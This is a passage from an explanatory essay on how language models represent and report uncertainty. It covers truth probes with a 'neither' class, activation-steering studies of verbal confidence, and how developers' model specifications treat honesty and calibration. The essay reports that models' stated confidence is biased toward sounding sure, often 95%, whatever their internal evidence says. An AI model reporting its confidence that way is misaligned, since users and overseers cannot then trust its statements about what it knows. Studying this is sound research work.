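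The researchers also pushed the models' activity along the "true" direction to test whether this made a sentence's correct ending more likely relative to a random one. Their probe's direction had a standardised effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for the simplest two-valued probe and 0.411 for another two-valued probe. The evidence for a third value therefore comes mainly from classification, and much less from this causal test.

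It is less clear what the third class represents. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mean it to cover missing information, as with the bridge, but research could not locate Staakess, because it doesn't exist. Frege would say that a sentence with such an empty name has no truth value, and Russell's analysis would make it false. The class therefore mixes statements whose truth is unknown with statements that may have no truth value. A probe could also identify the class by detecting strange names, and testing it on other subjects wouldn't reveal this if those also used invented words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements may not represent ambiguous or context-dependent facts.

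A better test would use real things and vary the reason for the uncertainty. It could ask about an obscure bridge whose opening date the model doesn't know, a bridge with two opening dates, and whether a man of exactly 1.75 m is tall. Looking up the date would resolve the first case and a clarifying question would resolve the second, but the third would remain unresolved after both. If a probe trained on invented cities labelled only the obscure bridge "neither", it would be detecting ignorance. If it gave all three cases that label, it would be detecting the lack of a clear answer, whatever the cause. The earlier experiment with patients who partly improved suggests that models' stated answers may fail such a test, since the models rarely chose "Neither" even when they had all the facts.

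### Internal state or imitation

A sceptic can say that a model's "90%" is only more text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it. This would explain why the numbers are often high and why they change with the wording of a prompt. The argument also predicts that a model makes up its confidence when asked, based on how the question and answer look.

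Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested that prediction, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate confidence. A language model processes text in order, so its activity at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If the model makes up its confidence rating on request, nothing at the line break should control that rating.

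Adding, at the line break, a pattern of activity associated with high confidence raised the model's stated confidence, and adding a low-confidence pattern lowered it. Adding either pattern one position later had no effect. Replacing the activity at the line break with activity recorded during a question the model was unsure about lowered its confidence in the current answer, although the current question and answer were unchanged. Swapping activity between two questions it was equally sure about had much less effect.

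Further tests, which blocked the routes information takes between positions, indicated that the model gathers information from the words of its answer, stores it at the line break, and retrieves it when it states its confidence. The stored activity also accounted for differences in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's words did not explain.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't invent its confidence at the last moment. But a sceptic could still argue that what the model computes and stores is a judgement about how confident a person would sound when giving that answer. The way to find out what the stored state represents is to test what it predicts.

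Kumaran provides the best evidence on what these reports measure. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". It gave the rating before being told about this decision. In four models without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for a measure based on the probabilities of the answer options. Stated confidence predicted the later decision clearly better than it predicted correctness, and the same was true of four reasoning models.

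Stated confidence predicts whether a model will abstain better than it predicts whether the model is correct. This could happen if stated confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstained whenever that estimate fell below a threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision to abstain, but was close to chance at predicting correctness. In Gemma 4, adding an activity pattern specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model later abstained.

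These results suggest that a stated percentage reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. That readiness is part of a credence, but a credence should also follow the evidence, and stated confidence added very little to what the option probabilities already indicated about which answers were right.

Other work suggests that models lose some evidence about their uncertainty when they report their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examined activity just before a model chose among several options. This activity could account for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a calibrated measure based on output probabilities, with little overlap between the two explained portions. Both measures seem to capture only part of a richer internal state. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a small group of components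 raised stated confidence. Within each model, these components were much the same across datasets, and they responded to the model's chosen answer largely regardless of whether it was right. They are not the whole mechanism, but they could explain how a model with useful internal signals ends up stating 95% confidence almost every time.

Both sides are partly right. A model's stated confidence draws on an internal state that forms before anyone asks how confident the model is, but putting that state into words adds a bias towards sounding sure. The evidence comes from open models, mostly of moderate size, because the experiments require access to a model's internal activity. It is unknown whether the same mechanism produced the low and fairly accurate numbers that Fable 5.2 gave about authorship.

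### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the five values around which the document is now organised. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

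Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). A third-party summary of the same title lists being calibrated among the constitution's standards of honesty, along with being truthful and not deceiving or manipulating people.

Both standards concern how a model's report relates to its belief, and neither distinguishes being unsure of a claim from the claim being only partly true. That distinction hardly matters in the bridge example. A model with a credence of 0.7 in 1932 meets both standards by saying "probably 1932", provided it is right about 70% of the time when it says "probably".

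Calibration gives no guidance on how a model should describe the man of 1.75 m, because there is no agreed answer about whether he is tall to score against. Truthfulness about uncertainty favours calling him a borderline case over saying "I'm 50% sure that he is tall", which suggests that the model is missing a fact even when it has his exact height.

A developer could make the distinction explicit with a pair of examples, one where the model lacks a date and one where it has every measurement. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A borderline claim would be more difficult when the model has all the facts, because the usual advice to express uncertainty would lead it to give the wrong kind of answer.
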